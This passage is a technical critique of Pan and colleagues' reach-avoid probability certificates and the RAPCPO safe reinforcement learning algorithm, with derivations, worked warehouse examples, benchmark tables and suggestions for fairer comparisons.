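Pan and colleagues allow random dynamics and require the vehicle to arrive safely with probability at least p. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate for a policy as a bounded function whose value at each starting state is at most the policy's probability of success from that state. If the certificate's value at a state is at least 0.9, the policy meets a requirement of p = 0.9 from that state.

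To obtain one, they choose a constant M > 0. The function g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere, and h is M in the unsafe set and −M elsewhere. For a fixed policy, V solves

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ E[V(x′)] } }

where E is the average over the next state. The update is a contraction for any γ below 1, so the solution is unique. If V is negative, −V/M is a certificate.

To see why, let u = −V/M, which is 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. In any other state where V is negative, g and h have no effect, so u is γ times its average value at the next step. Applying this repeatedly shows that u is at most the average of γᵀ over all runs, where T is the time of arrival at the target and unsuccessful runs count as zero. Since γᵀ is at most 1, this average is at most the probability of success, and runs that enter the unsafe set lower u further.

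Because the values at the boundary are fixed, every successful run ends at the same value. A few runs with very large margins therefore cannot offset many failures in this average, as they can in the two deterministic methods.

The bound can be far below the true probability of success for long trips. With γ = 0.999, a vehicle certain to arrive after 500 steps gets a certificate of only 0.61. Pan and colleagues therefore divide u by φ, the average of γᵀ over successful runs. Their equation gives the following values for the warehouse.

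| Policy | True probability of success | Certificate, γ = 0.99 | Certificate, γ = 0.999 | After division by φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.96 | 0.884 | 0.916 | 0.92 |
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.588 | 0.599 | 0.60 |

Even after the correction, the estimate is too low because each accident counts as −1 instead of 0. In the warehouse, it equals the probability of success minus the probability of a collision. Fast driving would meet a requirement of 0.7, but its estimate would be below that.

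If V and φ were exact, the corrected estimate would still be a lower bound on the probability of success, because u is at most φ times that probability. But the algorithm learns both with neural networks, and an error in either can make the estimate too high. The trained policy therefore has no guarantee, and Pan and colleagues do not call the estimate a certificate.

An earlier equation counts accidents as 0 and gives tighter bounds, but a learner gets no useful signal from it until it has reached the target. In the new equation, g caps V wherever V would otherwise be too high, and the designer can make g smaller near the target to guide the learner. With the same amount of training, this made a large difference to how often the policies arrived safely:

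| Task | Earlier equation | New equation |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot, noisy actions | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopping robot, noisy actions | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Point robot | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1% | 87.6% |

### Why the policies exceed the required probability

The learning algorithm, RAPCPO, updates the policy without a Lagrange multiplier. In states where the estimate is below p, it changes the policy to improve the chance of success. Elsewhere, it also tries to reduce cost. If the gradients for these two goals conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other.

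In the warehouse, this rule stops too early. Suppose p is 0.9 and the initial policy is to drive fast. The algorithm makes the policy more cautious until the estimate reaches 0.9, when the true probability of success is 0.95. Driving fast more often would now reduce cost but increase risk, so the two gradients are exactly opposite and the correction removes both. The expected cost stays at about 7.88, although 7.25 is achievable within the limit. If the initial policy is to drive slowly, the estimate is already above 0.9, so the policy never changes and the cost stays at 8.

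A network with thousands of parameters will rarely have exactly opposite gradients, but Pan and colleagues attribute the excess safety to this correction. They set p to 0.5 in the main tests, yet the success rates in the table range from 78% to 94%. Their convergence theorem covers only finite problems and local optima of the substitute objective, and it assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin.

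In a separate test on the hopping robot, p behaved more like a tuning weight than a probability limit. At p = 0, the robot hardly moved. Any value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at a moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved. A designer who needs a particular success rate would therefore have to find p by experiment, much as they would with a fixed multiplier.

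RAPCPO had the lowest costs on the four tasks in the table and about the same cost as RC-PPO on the pendulum. With equal training, it also had higher success rates than RC-PPO, at 78.5% versus 62.3% with the point robot and 88.7% versus 74.0% with the aircraft. Pan and colleagues gave RC-PPO twice as much training for the cost comparison, which makes that comparison more favourable to RC-PPO.

The Lagrangian comparison is less fair. The cost limit was RAPCPO's own average cost, and the only fixed multiplier tested was 0.1. RAPCPO only had to succeed half the time, while the constrained baselines had to keep expected collisions at zero, even in the tasks with random disturbances. If no policy can eliminate collisions in those tasks, the baselines' problem has no solution. RAPCPO also used a discount factor of 0.999 and the baselines 0.99, but Pan and colleagues tried the baselines with 0.999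 and they did worse.

### The missing comparison

The experiments give good reason not to train a vehicle with a discounted reward for arriving and a guessed limit on cost. But they do not test the Lagrangian method for the constrained problem itself, which minimises expected cost plus λ times the probability of failure. A learner could estimate this probability with a flag in the state and the probability gradient of Chen and colleagues, and update λ as it trains. For each of several required success rates, the researchers could then compare the costs of methods that achieve the same rate.

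Including tasks small enough to solve exactly would also help. None of these comparisons shows how far the learned policies were from the optimum, so a high cost could come from the wrong objective or from poor learning. When Schmid and colleagues compared learning with dynamic programming on the same objective, the learned policy missed a shortcut, which a difference in objective could not explain.

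The tests of RC-PPO and RAPCPO also report a single success rate, which counts both collisions and failures to arrive as failures. A success rate of 78% could mean that 22% of runs ended in a collision, or that 22% ran out of time without one. In the point-robot task, So and colleagues also allowed runs to start inside a hazard, where every policy fails immediately. Without separate collision rates, a designer with a risk budget of 0.1 cannot tell which of these policies would stay within it.
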